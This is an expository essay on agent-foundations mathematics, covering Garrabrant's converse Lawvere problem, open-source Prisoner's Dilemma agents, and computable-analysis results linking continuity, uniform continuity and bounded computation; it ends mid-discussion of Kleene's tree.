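# Continuity and uniform continuity as stand-ins for bounded computation in models of agents

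## What problem in models of agents is continuity meant to solve?

A mathematical model of an agent usually describes the agent by its policy, the rule that determines what it does from what it observes. Real agents, whether people or computer programs, cannot follow every such rule, so a realistic model needs some condition on which rules count as policies. The natural condition is computability, which requires that some program can work out what the policy prescribes. Some models in agent foundations, the part of AI alignment research that studies what agents are and how they can reason about themselves, instead require continuity. This condition comes from topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with nearness, and roughly means that a small change in what the agent observes makes only a small change in what it does.

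Continuity is distinct from computation and simpler. Interest in it grew out of a difficulty in modeling agents that observe other agents.

### Agents that read each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Ordinarily the players choose without seeing each other's reasoning. In open-source game theory, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before it acts. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines the setting through a set of programs, each of which halts and outputs an action when run on any program in the set, including itself. Tennenholtz's CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's code is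 identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, they cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different program.

The programs may also randomise, with each one settling on a probability of cooperating. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe an agent that searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q; if not, it defects. For large k and q of at least 0.5, two such agents both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.8 when q is 0.9, even though each agent's behaviour depends on the other's, which might seem to make both searches fail. Simulation can also handle this circularity. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses agents that usually simulate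 the opponent but, with a small probability ε, act without simulating it. When two of them meet, the chain of simulations ends once it reaches an agent that acts without simulating, which eventually happens.

These results concern carefully designed agents. Ideally, a general theory of agents that observe other agents would include an agent for every policy, so that the theorist would not have to explain why some ways of responding to others are missing.

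### The agent that does the opposite

For yes-or-no policies this ideal is out of reach. Write f(a, b) for what agent a does on observing agent b, and suppose that every action is either "cooperate" or "defect", with nothing left to chance. With two agents there are already four possible policies, so two of them have no agent. Infinitely many agents do no better. Consider the following rule: find out what the opponent does when it meets a copy of itself, and do the opposite. If some agent u follows this rule, then f(u, b) is the opposite of f(b, b) for every agent b. Now let u meet itself. The action f(u, u) would have to be the opposite of f(u, u), and no action is its own opposite. Hence no agent follows the rule. (This is Cantor's diagonal argument, of which Lawvere's fixed-point theorem is a very general form.)

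Restricting the policies to computable ones does not help either, as long as every program must halt. Sam Eisenstat (2017) recalls the corresponding argument for functions on the natural numbers in *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem*. Suppose that a computable function f(i, n), defined for all i and n, listed every computable function that always gives an answer. Then g(n) = f(n, n) + 1 would appear in the list at some place i, and g(i) would equal g(i) + 1. Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, avoid the contradiction because they may run forever, and a machine that tries to add one to the result of a computation that never ends also runs forever. But an agent that runs forever never acts. The definition that Duclaux and colleagues use requires every pair of programs to halt, so it excludes the contrarian from the start.

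The same problem arises in ordinary games. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails; the first wins if the choices match, the second if they differ. If both players are deterministic machines and each can predict the other, no pair of choices is stable. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) note in *Reflective Oracles* that classical game theory deals with this by letting players choose probabilities, and that in the only equilibrium each plays heads with probability 0.5. Probabilities also remove the contradiction in the contrarian's case. Let f(a, b) now be the probability that a cooperates with b, and let u cooperate with b with probability 1 − f(b, b). When u meets itself, the condition becomes f(u, u) = 1 − f(u, u), which 1/2 satisfies.

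Probabilities alone are not enough, however. A cruder contrarian could cooperate for certain if f(b, b) is below 1/2 and defect for certain otherwise. Let p be the probability that it cooperates with itself. If p is below 1/2, the rule makes p equal to 1, and if p is 1/2 or more, the rule makes p equal to 0. No value of p is consistent, because the response jumps at 1/2. Now suppose that a rule r turns the opponent's probability p into a response r(p) without any jump. The graph of r starts at or above the line r(p) = p when p is 0 and ends at or below it when p is 1, so it must meet the line somewhere, and the value of p at that point is consistent. Continuity thus excludes rules that defeat themselves in this way, and it appears to leave a great many others.

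### Nearness, continuity and computation

To define what it means for a policy towards agents to have no jumps, we have to specify which agents are near each other. The simplest way is to use a metric space, which is a set with a distance between any two points. The distance is zero only from a point to itself, is the same in both directions, and is never longer than a detour through a third point. For example, infinite strings of 0s and 1s form a metric space if two strings that first differ at bit n + 1 are 2^(−n) apart.

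A topological space describes nearness without using numerical distances. It consists of a set and a family of its subsets, called open sets, which must include the empty set, the whole set, every union of open sets, and every intersection of finitely many of them. In a metric space, a set is open if it contains, along with each of its points, everything within some distance of that point. Other topological spaces cannot be defined by a distance. For example, a space can have two points, "halts" and "runs forever", whose open sets are the empty set, the whole set and the set containing only "halts". These open sets reflect the fact that an observer can establish by waiting that a running program has halted, but never that it will run forever.

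A function is continuous if, for every open set of outputs, the inputs that lead into it form an open set. In metric spaces, this means that at each point, any desired output accuracy can be achieved by knowing the input accurately enough. Squaring a real number is continuous, but the input accuracy needed depends on the number. To know x² to within 0.01, one needs x to within about 0.0005 near 10 and about 0.000005 near 1,000. A function is uniformly continuous if, for each output accuracy, the same input accuracy works at every point. Halving a number is uniformly continuous because an input error of 0.02 always produces an output error of 0.01, but squaring is not uniformly continuous on the whole real line. A modulus of continuity gives a sufficient input accuracy for each output accuracy. For squaring on the interval from 0 to 10, dividing the desired output accuracy by 20 gives a valid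 modulus.

Squaring becomes uniformly continuous on that interval because the interval is compact, and every continuous function on a compact metric space is uniformly continuous. A space is compact if, whenever a collection of open sets covers it, finitely many of those sets already cover it. The numbers greater than 0 and up to 1 are not compact, because the sets of numbers above 1/2, above 1/3, above 1/4 and so on cover them, but any finite selection of these sets misses some numbers close to 0. The function 1/x is continuous on this space but not uniformly continuous. David Simmons, in the discussion under *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017), suggests thinking of compactness as the absence of singularities in the space: the singularity of 1/x is at 0, and that of x² is at infinity.

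A surjection is a function that reaches every element of its target. Squaring is a surjection from the real numbers to the non-negative real numbers, but not to all real numbers, because no real number squares to −1. A function is computable if some program halts with the right answer on every input. For example, a program can test whether any whole number is prime. If the answer is a real number, the program must compute it to any requested accuracy. An oracle is an outside source of answers. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes a machine that writes a question on a special tape and continues according to the oracle's reply. An oracle that reports which programs halt would settle questions that no program can settle in every case.

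### Garrabrant's model

Scott Garrabrant, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combined these ideas into a model in *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2018, first posted in March 2017). In the model, an agent makes an observation and then takes one of two actions, possibly at random. Its policy is a function from the space of observations to [0,1] that gives the probability of one of the actions. Garrabrant then supposes that the agent observes only one other agent, so the observations are themselves agents. If X is the space of agents, each policy is a continuous function from X to [0,1], and the policy map sends each agent to its policy in [0,1]^X, the space of all such functions. The open problem is whether some topological space X has a continuous surjection onto [0,1]^X. Garrabrant named this the converse Lawvere problem in a follow-up, *The Ubiquitous Converse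 Lawvere Problem* (2017).

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, object that traditional models treat an agent as cleanly separated from its environment and acting on it from outside. The setting reflects this wider concern because an agent in X is one of the things that agents in X observe.

Garrabrant wants the policy map to be surjective so that every continuous policy is carried out by some agent. The map should also be continuous, because a small change in an agent should make only a small change in its policy, and because other agents respond to that policy. Suppose b wants to treat each opponent a exactly as a treats some fixed agent c. The probability f(a, c) depends continuously on a's policy, but it is a continuous function of a, and so a possible policy for b, only if a's policy varies continuously with a. If the map is both continuous and surjective, b must exist.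 Garrabrant uses this argument in the follow-up post to show that for any agent there is another that responds to every opponent as the opponent responds to the first. Showing that the two can be the same agent, which would be a perfectly fair player of the Prisoner's Dilemma, takes a stronger assumption.

Garrabrant allows different agents to have the same policy, since a surjection need not be one-to-one. An earlier version of the question required a homeomorphism, a continuous one-to-one correspondence whose inverse is also continuous, and Eisenstat showed that none exists.

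A "continuous surjection onto [0,1]^X" is defined only once [0,1]^X has a topology, and *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) points out that topological spaces in general do not come with suitable function spaces. Garrabrant therefore also gives a version of the problem that avoids this issue: find a space X and a continuous function f(agent, opponent) with values in [0,1] such that every continuous function from X to [0,1] equals f(a, ·) for some agent a.

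### Why topology rather than Turing machines

Much of the appeal of Garrabrant's topological model is that it involves no programming language, no length bound and no question of halting. Results about programs that read each other tend to depend on details of the programs. For example, one of the agents that Critch and colleagues study cooperates unless it finds a proof, within k characters, that its opponent will defect. Against a program that always defects, this agent cooperates when k is 10, because the proof does not fit, and defects when k is a billion. Critch and colleagues also see Tennenholtz's reliance on a programming language invented for the purpose as a shortcoming. Garrabrant thought that an alternative built from machines with a special oracle might offer every benefit of the topological model except simplicity.

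The model is simple, but it requires someone to specify which agents are close together. Similarity of source code is a poor guide, because changing one letter can turn a program that always cooperates into one that always defects. Declaring every set of programs open would make every function on them continuous, so the crude contrarian would again count as a legitimate policy and the contradiction would return. The topology on X therefore has to track behaviour, at least roughly, and the model does not explain where such a topology comes from.

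Whether sensible agents behave continuously is also debatable. One commenter on Garrabrant's post observed that the best reply in Matching Pennies is discontinuous. The player who wants to match should always choose heads against an opponent who favours heads even slightly, and always choose tails against one who slightly favours tails. If agents in X can vary continuously from one kind of opponent to the other, no agent in X plays this reply perfectly. A continuous policy can come close by changing steeply when the opponent's probability of heads is near 0.5, so the objection applies more to perfect play than to good play.

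Garrabrant says little about limits on computation when giving reasons for continuity. Simmons made that connection in the comments, proposing that an agent has limited resources for telling inputs apart and that a modulus of continuity measures those resources. Alex Mennen replied with a constant function whose value is a number that no program can compute. If the number is between 0 and 1 and the function is read as a policy, the policy is as continuous as possible, yet no program can carry it out exactly. This leaves open what continuity does capture about limited computation.

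The other question, Garrabrant's own, is whether a space of agents can contain an agent for every continuous policy towards the agents in that space. The contrarian argument does not rule this out, since a continuous response to a probability always has a fixed point, but that does not show that such a space exists. In November 2017 Eisenstat answered a version of the question using oracle machines instead of topology, and described the topological version as still open. Garrabrant had written that a positive answer would be valuable for decision theory, and that a negative one would help mostly in finding out how close to a positive answer one can get.

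## Why is every computable function of a continuous quantity continuous?

A program cannot take in all the infinitely many digits of a real number such as π at once, so it works with approximations. This alone rules out jumps in any function it computes. Computable analysis, the study of computation with real numbers and other infinite objects, makes this point precise. *Computability and analysis* (Avigad and Brattka, 2012) traces the observation to Émile Borel, who around 1912 called a number computable if, for every n, one can obtain a rational number within 1/n of it. Borel added that a function with a jump at a computable value cannot be computable.

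### Machines that read names

In computable analysis, a machine receives a real number as a name, an infinite stream of finite approximations that identifies the number. Schröder's *Admissibly Represented Spaces and Qcb-Spaces* (2020) describes the usual choice, a list of rational numbers q₀, q₁, q₂, … in which qₖ lies within 2^(−k) of the number. Each number has many names. For example, 0, 0, 0, … and 1, 1/2, 1/4, … are both names of 0.

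The standard machine model is Klaus Weihrauch's type-2 machine. *Dividing by zero* (2016) describes it as a Turing machine that never halts and whose output head moves only to the right, so it writes an endless stream and cannot change anything it has written. A function f is type-2 computable if a single machine turns every name of every x into a name of f(x). Different names of x may produce different output streams, as long as each stream is a name of f(x). For a policy, the input would be a name of the opponent and the output a name of the probability of cooperating.

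Suppose that a machine M computes f in this sense. The proof that f is continuous at a point x has four steps.

1. Give M an especially accurate name of x, in which each qₖ lies within half the permitted error, 2^(−k−1).
2. Wait until M has written its approximation pₙ, which must lie within 2^(−n) of f(x). This happens after finitely many steps, so M has read only finitely many entries of the name, say the first N.
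3. Take any number y within 2^(−N) of x. Each of those N entries lies within the permitted error of y as well, because the slack in the name absorbs the difference between x and y. The same N entries therefore also begin a name of y.
4. Run M on that name of y. It reads the same N entries, takes the same steps and writes the same pₙ. Since M is correct for y too, pₙ lies within 2^(−n) of f(y), and so f(x) and f(y) differ by at most 2 × 2^(−n).

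We can make this difference as small as we like by choosing a larger n, so f is continuous at x. The argument works because M uses only a finite part of its input for each piece of output. The number N may depend on x, so the argument proves that f is continuous but not that it is uniformly continuous.

### A question that a program cannot always answer

Consider a program that should answer "yes" if a real number is at least 0 and "no" if it is below 0. Feed it the approximations 0.0, 0.00, 0.000 and so on, each accurate to one unit in its last decimal place. (If these were the digits of an ordinary decimal, the absence of a minus sign would settle the question at once. But the approximation 0.00, with an error of up to 0.01, leaves the sign open.)

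Suppose the program, given 0, answers "yes" after reading seven approximations. The number −0.00000001 has a name that begins with the same seven, so the program would wrongly answer "yes" for that number too. If it answers "no", it is wrong about 0. The same holds for any finite number of approximations, so a program that never gives a wrong answer must run forever when the number is 0.

The difficulty arises only at 0. For −0.00000001, the ninth approximation is accurate enough to show that the number is negative, and for any other nonzero number, some approximation is accurate enough to show its sign. Borel had noticed the same asymmetry. If two numbers differ, enough precision will show it, but no amount of precision will show that they are equal.

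The crude contrarian's response jumps when the opponent's probability reaches 1/2, so it has the same problem at that point. No machine that learns the probability from approximations can carry out this rule. Requiring continuity therefore excludes the crude contrarian for a reason unrelated to self-reference.

### Why the choice of names matters

Even simple arithmetic becomes impossible when the names are ordinary decimals, which seem more natural than lists of rationals. Schröder gives an example that goes back to Alan Turing. A machine that has to multiply by 3 reads 0.333… and must begin its output with either "0." or "1.". It has to choose after finitely many 3s, but the next digit may be a 4, which makes the product larger than 1 and "0." wrong, or a 2, which makes the product smaller than 1 and "1." wrong. Multiplication by 3 is continuous, so the problem is the names. In a correction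 published in 1937, Turing replaced ordinary binary digits with a system based on overlapping intervals and credited the idea to L. E. J. Brouwer.

The general condition in *Computable Bases* (2025) is that the names are "admissible". A function between two spaces is then continuous in the ordinary sense exactly when some continuous function on names carries it out. Lists of rationals with a known error are admissible for the real numbers, but decimals are not.

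Names can also define a topology on a space of agents that has none. Schröder counts a set of points as open if every name of a point in the set has a finite beginning that already guarantees membership. Two agents are then hard to tell apart if their names can agree for a long time. The topology in Garrabrant's model might come from names in this way, although someone must still decide what an agent reveals about itself and in what order. If every name starts with the agent's complete source code, a finite beginning identifies the agent, and every set is open.

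### What an oracle can add

Every computable function of a continuous quantity is continuous, but the converse is false. Mennen's counterexample is a constant function whose value is uncomputable. However, a machine with a suitable oracle can compute any continuous function on the real numbers.

The oracle stores a table that records, for every pair of intervals I and J with rational endpoints, whether f sends every point of I into J. For squaring, the table would contain a "yes" for the pair (2.99, 3.01) and (8.9, 9.1), because the squares of all points in the first interval lie between 8.94 and 9.07. Pairs of rational intervals can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the table fits into one infinite list of yes-or-no entries. *Point-to-set principles in dynamical systems* (2026) uses a similar table, with balls in place of intervals, to prove the result for all complete separable metric spaces.

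To find f(x) to within 2^(−n), the machine reads the name of x entry by entry. From each qₖ it forms the interval of all numbers less than 2^(1−k) away from qₖ, which must contain x. It then searches the table for an interval J of radius 2^(−n) such that f maps one of these input intervals into J. When it finds one, it writes the midpoint of J, which is within 2^(−n) of f(x). The search succeeds because f is continuous, so it maps all points close enough to x into a small neighbourhood of f(x), and the input intervals eventually shrink enough to contain only such points. If f jumps at x, the search for a small enough J can go on forever.

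For a continuous function f on the interval from 0 to 1, the oracle can store a simpler list, which gives for each n the rational coefficients of a polynomial that stays within 2^(−n) of f everywhere on the interval. Pauly and Ziegler (2011), in *Relative Computability and Uniform Continuity of Relations*, point to the Weierstrass approximation theorem, which guarantees that such polynomials exist. The machine looks up the polynomial and evaluates it at x.

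No oracle can make a discontinuous function computable. The proof of continuity used only the fact that M had read finitely many entries of the name when it wrote pₙ. The proof still works if M consults an oracle, because two inputs whose names agree on the entries read so far lead to the same queries and the same answers. Ziegler remarks in *Real Hypercomputation and Continuity* that the theorem depends only on the information available to the machine, and contrasts it with computation on finite strings, where every function is computable with a suitable oracle. An oracle can store the function's value for every finite string, but a machine computing on real numbers can never give the oracle the whole input, because it has read only finitely many entries of the name when it makes a query.

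A continuous function is therefore one that a program could compute given unlimited stored advice. The advice can be infinite and uncomputable, but it must be fixed before the input arrives. For example, take the number between 0 and 1 whose nth base-4 digit after the point is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it runs forever. An agent that cooperates with exactly this probability, whoever it faces, has a constant policy, which is continuous, but anyone who could compute the probability could solve the halting problem. There are only countably many programs, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but uncountably many constant policies, so almost all constant policies are uncomputable.

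Pauly and Ziegler mention that the equivalence led the logician Dana Scott to consider continuity as an approximation to computability. In the discussion under Garrabrant's post, Mennen likewise called continuity "a good metaphor for computability", but stressed that we really want computability without an oracle. Continuity captures one limitation of real reasoners very well, which is that they act on finite information about what they observe. It leaves out running time and the limits on what they can know beforehand or work out from that information. There is also no simple way to state how much advice a continuous policy needs. Pauly and Ziegler note that a continuous function usually has no least oracle, that is, no single weakest body of advice that suffices to compute it.

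Ziegler also investigated whether weaker names would make jumps computable. One weaker kind of name lists rationals that converge to x at no known rate, so no finite number of them guarantees anything about x. If the output may be of the same kind, the machine can revise it any number of times. Vasco Brattka and Peter Hertling proved, surprisingly, that the functions computable in this way are still continuous. A jump can be computed if a name of x instead lists rationals whose least upper bound is x, which gives better and better lower bounds. A machine can then compute the function that is 0 for x ≤ 0 and 1 for x > 0 by writing 0 until it sees a positive rational and 1 from then on. But no finite part of the output confirms that the value is 0, because a 1 might still follow, so an agent that had to act on the output would not know when to stop waiting.

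### When the input is a program

The agents in open-source game theory receive source code rather than a stream of approximations. For real numbers, the corresponding model comes from the Russian school of Andrei Markov. The input is a program that generates a name of x, so only computable numbers can be inputs, and the machine must turn it into a program that generates a name of f(x). The argument from finite use no longer applies, because the machine can read the whole program, which completely describes x. *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute* (Hoyrup and Rojas, 2014) emphasises that a finite part of a stream fits infinitely many numbers, whereas a program fits only one.

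Even so, by the Kreisel–Lacombe–Shoenfield–Tseitin theorem, if an algorithm of Markov's kind gives a value f(x) for every computable real number x, then f is continuous on the computable numbers. *Computable analysis on the space of marked groups* (2021) dates the theorem for functions on infinite sequences of natural numbers to 1957, and Tseitin's independent proof for a much wider class of spaces, including the real numbers, to 1962. *Denjoy, Demuth, and Density* (2013) adds that a type-2 machine can compute f on the computable numbers from streams alone, so for functions defined on all computable real numbers, having the program for x gives no advantage over reading its output.

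The sign test shows why a program can't compute a function across a jump. Suppose a procedure D could take any program for a computable number and decide whether the number is at least 0. For any Turing machine T, we can write a program that simulates T step by step and outputs 0 while T is running. If T halts at step t, the program outputs −2^(−t) from then on. This is a valid name because each earlier 0 is within its permitted error of the final value, −2^(−t). The number is 0 if T runs forever and negative if T halts, so D would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. *A generalization of Markov's approach to the continuity problem* (2023) traces this idea to a 1963 article by Markov, which showed that no algorithm can distinguish the limit of a computable sequence from the sequence's terms. The full theorem is harder to prove because it must exclude every discontinuity, not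 only those that a program can locate.

The result for programs is much more fragile than the one for streams, because it depends on the halting problem being unsolvable. *Revising Type-2 Computation and Degrees of Discontinuity* considers machines that have an oracle for the halting problem. Given an ordinary program for a number, such a machine can decide the number's sign by asking the oracle whether a search for an approximation that proves the number negative would ever end. The same oracle does not help a machine that reads the number as a stream decide its sign. Hoyrup and Rojas point out more generally that, with a powerful enough oracle, every function on computable numbers becomes computable in Markov's sense.

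The theorem for programs also covers only the computable numbers, and a function can be continuous on all of these without being continuous on the real line. Avigad and Brattka describe an example by Oliver Aberth, which takes an increasing computable sequence of numbers whose limit is not computable and places a peak at each number, each peak steeper than the last. The peaks accumulate at the limit, so no continuous function on the whole line agrees with this one. But because no program computes the limit, it is not one of the function's inputs, and the function is still continuous at every computable number.

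Programs do carry some extra information, even though it is useless for computing functions like f. Hoyrup and Rojas prove that for a wide range of tasks, including confirming that an object has some property, this information amounts to an upper bound on the length of the shortest program for the object. For example, take a stream of zeros in which a single 1 may appear at some position n, and let h be a computable function that grows without limit, but very slowly. The stream has the property if no 1 ever appears, or if the stream has a program shorter than h(n). A machine given a program of length 100 for the stream can run it and confirm the property once the program has output enough zeros that h exceeds 100 at every later position. If a 1 appears after that, the program is shorter than h(n), and if none appears, the property holds anyway. A machine that only reads the stream can never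 confirm the property when every digit is zero, because a 1 may still appear at a position that has no short description.

The theorem also requires f(x) to depend on the number x and not on the program that generates it, which is important when applying the theorem to agents. CliqueBot does not meet the corresponding condition, because it can treat two programs differently even if they always behave the same way. The theorem therefore offers some support for requiring continuity of agents that respond to what their opponents do, but none for agents that respond to how their opponents' code is written.

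### Tests that overlap

A machine that cannot decide whether a number x between 0 and 1 is at least 1/2 can still choose a true statement from "x is below 2/3" and "x is above 1/3". At least one of these is always true, and both are true when x is between 1/3 and 2/3. The machine reads the entry q₃, which is within 1/8 of x. If q₃ is below 1/2, then x is below 5/8, and the machine outputs "x is below 2/3". If q₃ is at least 1/2, then x is at least 3/8, and the machine outputs "x is above 1/3". It therefore always gives a correct answer after reading one approximation.

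Suppose x is 1/2. One name of x may have 0.49 as the entry q₃, and another may have 0.51. The machine outputs "below 2/3" for the first name and "above 1/3" for the second, although both name the same number. Every machine that performs this test correctly must give different outputs for different names of some number. If the output depended only on x, the machine would compute a function from the interval to a set of two answers, and this function would have to be continuous. A continuous function on an interval cannot switch between two separate values, so the output would be the same for every x. But the only correct output is "below 2/3" for 0 and "above 1/3" for 1.

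Computable analysts treat such a test as a multivalued function, which assigns to each input a set of acceptable answers. Pauly and Ziegler use this example, with 0 and 1 as the answers. Schröder discusses a general version, which tests whether x is less than y and may give either answer if y exceeds x by less than ε. Norbert Müller built a similar test into iRRAM, a software package for exact calculation with real numbers. *Semantics, Specification Logic, and Hoare Logic of Exact Real Computation* (2016) calls an answer "nonextensional" if it depends on the code of x.

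A diagonal argument can fail if its result is not allowed to depend on names. In *The Countable Reals*, Bauer and Hanson (2026) examine Cantor's proof that no sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, … contains all the real numbers. The proof constructs a missing number by repeatedly shrinking an interval to avoid the next term of the sequence. In the interval from 0 to 1, for example, one can keep the lowest fifth if the term is above 2/5, and the highest fifth if it is below 3/5. A machine can carry out this test because the two conditions overlap, but the number it ends up with may depend on the names of the terms. Joseph Miller showed that this dependence cannot always be removed. He constructed a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 with the following property. If a program computes a number between 0 and 1 from the sequence, and gets the same number whichever names of the terms it reads, then that number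 is already in the sequence.

Garrabrant's model also rules out name-dependence, since f(a, b) is a single probability for each pair of agents. An agent that used an overlapping test to choose between cooperating and defecting could act promptly against every opponent, but it might cooperate with an opponent under one name and defect against the same opponent under another. Its behaviour would then not be a policy in Garrabrant's sense, even though a program could easily carry it out.

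## Does uniform continuity measure how much computation an agent needs?

The proof that every computable function is continuous puts no limit on how much of its input a machine may read. A machine might answer after ten entries of one name and need ten billion entries of another. An agent that has to act by a deadline cannot work this way, so we might require a single limit on effort for every input. In the discussion under Garrabrant's post, Simmons suggested the modulus as a measure of resources, as part of a wider case for using uniform continuity in models of agents. Mennen disputed most of this case but restated one part of it in a later summary: if an agent must be able to compute its policy to any desired precision, with an amount of computation that does not depend on the input, the policy must be uniformly continuous.

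### A fixed limit on reading

Mennen's statement follows from the earlier continuity proof with one change. In that proof, the number of entries the machine reads before writing a given approximation may depend on x. If one number is enough for every x under every name, the same input accuracy works everywhere, so the function is uniformly continuous. A limit on running time has the same effect, because a machine can read at most one symbol per step.

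Bacho, Selivanova and Ziegler (2026), in *Complexity Theory for Integrable Functions*, count accuracy in bits. Their modulus μ(n) of a function f is the smallest m such that inputs within 2^(−m) of each other have outputs within 2^(−n) of each other, so about μ(n) correct bits of the input are enough for n correct bits of the output. If a machine computes f to within 2^(−n) in t(n) steps, then μ(n) is at most t(n + 2). On the interval from 0 to 1, μ(n) is n + 1 for squaring. For the square root it is 2n, because it magnifies small differences near 0. For example, the square roots of 0 and 0.0001 are 0.01 apart.

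Some continuous functions need far more input. *Quantitative Coding and Complexity Theory of Continuous Data* (Lim and Ziegler, 2020) discusses h(x) = 1/ln(e/x), with h(0) = 0, which rises extremely steeply at 0. Guaranteeing that h(x) is below 2^(−10) requires knowing that x is below about 2^(−1,476). For 2^(−20), the exponent is roughly 1.5 million. The modulus of h is exponential in n. If one agent applies h to a probability that another agent computed with h, the modulus of the combined response is doubly exponential, and each further agent adds another exponential.

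On Simmons's view, a more powerful agent can react to finer differences between its inputs, so it may have a larger modulus. (Simmons also used this idea to give an intuitive reason for an impossibility theorem about Garrabrant's problem.)

### Decision trees

A simple example is an agent that observes an infinite string of 0s and 1s and answers yes or no. The two answers are a fixed distance apart, so outputs that are close enough must be equal. *Brouwer's fan theorem* (2020) shows that a function from such strings to the whole numbers is uniformly continuous exactly when there is a number N such that the first N bits always determine its value. A uniformly continuous yes-or-no policy is therefore a finite decision tree, in which the agent reads bits one at a time, branches on each, and answers after at most N bits.

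The smallest such N is the number of bits the agent has to read in the worst case, which can be far more than it typically reads. Suppose an agent looks for the first 1 among the first 100 bits and cooperates if it finds that 1 in an even position. N is 100, but on a random string the agent reads only about two bits on average. N also counts bits as if the agent had to read from the beginning. If an agent cooperates when the millionth bit is 1, its N is one million, although an agent that could look up any bit directly would need to read only one.

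N is also a poor measure of how much the agent has to do with the bits after reading them. There are 2^(2^N) yes-or-no policies that depend only on the first N bits, but fewer than 2^L programs shorter than L bits. So for N = 30, more than half of the policies have no program shorter than about a billion bits, and an agent following one of them can do little better than store the whole table of answers. The policy of cooperating when the number of 1s among the first 30 bits is even has the same N but takes only a few lines of code.

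### Mennen's counterexamples and Simmons's replies

Mennen gave three examples to show that neither uniform continuity nor computability implies the other. One is a constant function with an uncomputable value, which is uniformly continuous even though no algorithm computes it. The other two are computable functions that are not uniformly continuous.

One of them is sin(1/x) for 0 < x ≤ 1. As x approaches 0, the function swings between −1 and 1 over shorter and shorter intervals. Near x = 0.00016, for example, it goes from 1 to −1 while x changes by less than 0.0000001. No single input accuracy is therefore enough for every x. But a machine can compute the function at any given x. It reads the name of x until it knows that x exceeds some positive rational number. That number determines how accurately the machine needs to know x, and it reads on to that accuracy.

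This space has a gap at 0, and one might blame the gap for the problem. Mennen therefore added an example in infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, which has no such gaps. We can describe its points as infinite lists of real numbers whose squares have a finite sum, with an infinite version of Pythagoras's theorem for the distances. Let eₙ be the list with 1 in position n and 0 everywhere else. Mennen places a cone-shaped bump around each eₙ, fₙ(x) = max(0, 1/2 − ‖x − eₙ‖), where ‖x − eₙ‖ is the distance from x to eₙ, and adds up n·fₙ(x) over all n. The centres are about 1.41 apart and each bump extends only 1/2 from its centre, so the bumps do not overlap. To compute the sum at x, a machine first reads x to within 0.1. That leaves at most one bump that x could be on, and the machine then reads x as accurately as the slope of that bump requires. The slope of the nth bump is n, however, and all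 the centres are at distance 1 from the origin. Even on a bounded part of the space, then, no single input accuracy is enough. (The values of this function exceed 1, but bumps of equal height that become narrower as n grows would give a policy with the same property.)

Simmons replied that uniform continuity was never supposed to provide an algorithm on its own. It provides one if one can also compute the modulus and the function's values on a dense sequence, a list of points that comes arbitrarily close to every point. Mennen answered that uniform continuity isn't needed for this, because a computable "local" modulus, which gives an accuracy for each point separately, works just as well.

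For sin(1/x), whose only singularity is at 0, Simmons proposed requiring uniform continuity only away from singularities. For every n, the function would have to be uniformly continuous on the points within distance n of a chosen origin and at least 1/n from every singularity. Simmons's own example was the map that sends a point x of Hilbert space to x/‖x‖², whose only singularity is also at 0. If two points are at least α from 0 and within ε of each other, their images are within Cε/α² of each other for some constant C. Continuity alone does not give this estimate. Mennen did not see why one should tolerate singularities in some places and insist on uniform continuity everywhere else. Simmons conceded the point of the Hilbert space example but found it "a little pathological". Mennen also objected that uniform continuity depends on the metric, which can change without affecting what machines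 can compute.

The two positions are more compatible than the exchange suggests. Mennen's computable functions show that a machine can finish on every input without having a time limit that holds for all of them, and Simmons's condition applies to agents that have such a limit. No machine can compute sin(1/x), or the sum of the bumps, to a given accuracy within a time limit that holds for every input. The choice of condition for a model of agents therefore depends on whether the agents may take longer over some observations than others.

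### How compactness supplies a limit

On a compact space the choice makes no difference, because a limit exists even if nobody imposes one. Suppose a machine gives a yes-or-no answer on every infinite bit string, and consider all the finite strings after which it has not yet answered. If there were infinitely many of these, then infinitely many would begin with 0 or infinitely many would begin with 1. We can choose a first bit that begins infinitely many of them, then choose a second bit in the same way among the strings that begin with the first, and so on. The chosen bits form an infinite string on which the machine never answers, which contradicts the assumption. So there are only finitely many such strings, and the longest of them determines N. A program can find a valid N by running the machine on all strings of length 1, then length 2, and so on, until the machine answers on every string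 of some length.

In *Representation Theory of Compact Metric Spaces and Computational Complexity of Continuous Data*, Kawamura, Lim and colleagues (2018) state that if a machine's possible input bit streams form a compact set, then some function t(n) bounds the number of steps it takes to write its first n output symbols, whatever the input. This holds with or without an oracle.

For real numbers, the streams form a compact set only if we choose the names carefully. Lim and Ziegler point out that if a name can use any fractions, it can approximate 1/2 by (1 + 2^k)/2^(k+1) for an enormous k, and reading such a fraction can take arbitrarily long. If we instead fix the denominator of the nth approximation at 2^n, every computable function on the interval from 0 to 1 has a time limit that depends only on the accuracy required.

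### When programs generate all the inputs

The argument from compactness assumes that the machine answers on every infinite string, including those that no program can generate. If the agents in a model are programs, we might require an answer only on strings that programs can generate, and then the argument fails. *König's Lemma and the Kleene Tree* (Bauer, 2006) explains the standard counterexample, by the logician Stephen Kleene.

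We number the programs and the bits of a string 0, 1, 2 and so on. A finite string of length n belongs to the tree unless, for some i below n, program i halts on input i within n steps and outputs bit i of the string. A program can check whether a string belongs. The tree contains strings of every length n, since we can choose each bit i to differ from the output of program i on input i if that program halts within n steps. But no program generates an infinite string whose beginnings all belong to the tree. Suppose program e generated such a string, outputting bit i on each input i. On input e, it would output bit e after some number of steps s, so every beginning of the string longer than both e and s would be outside the tree.

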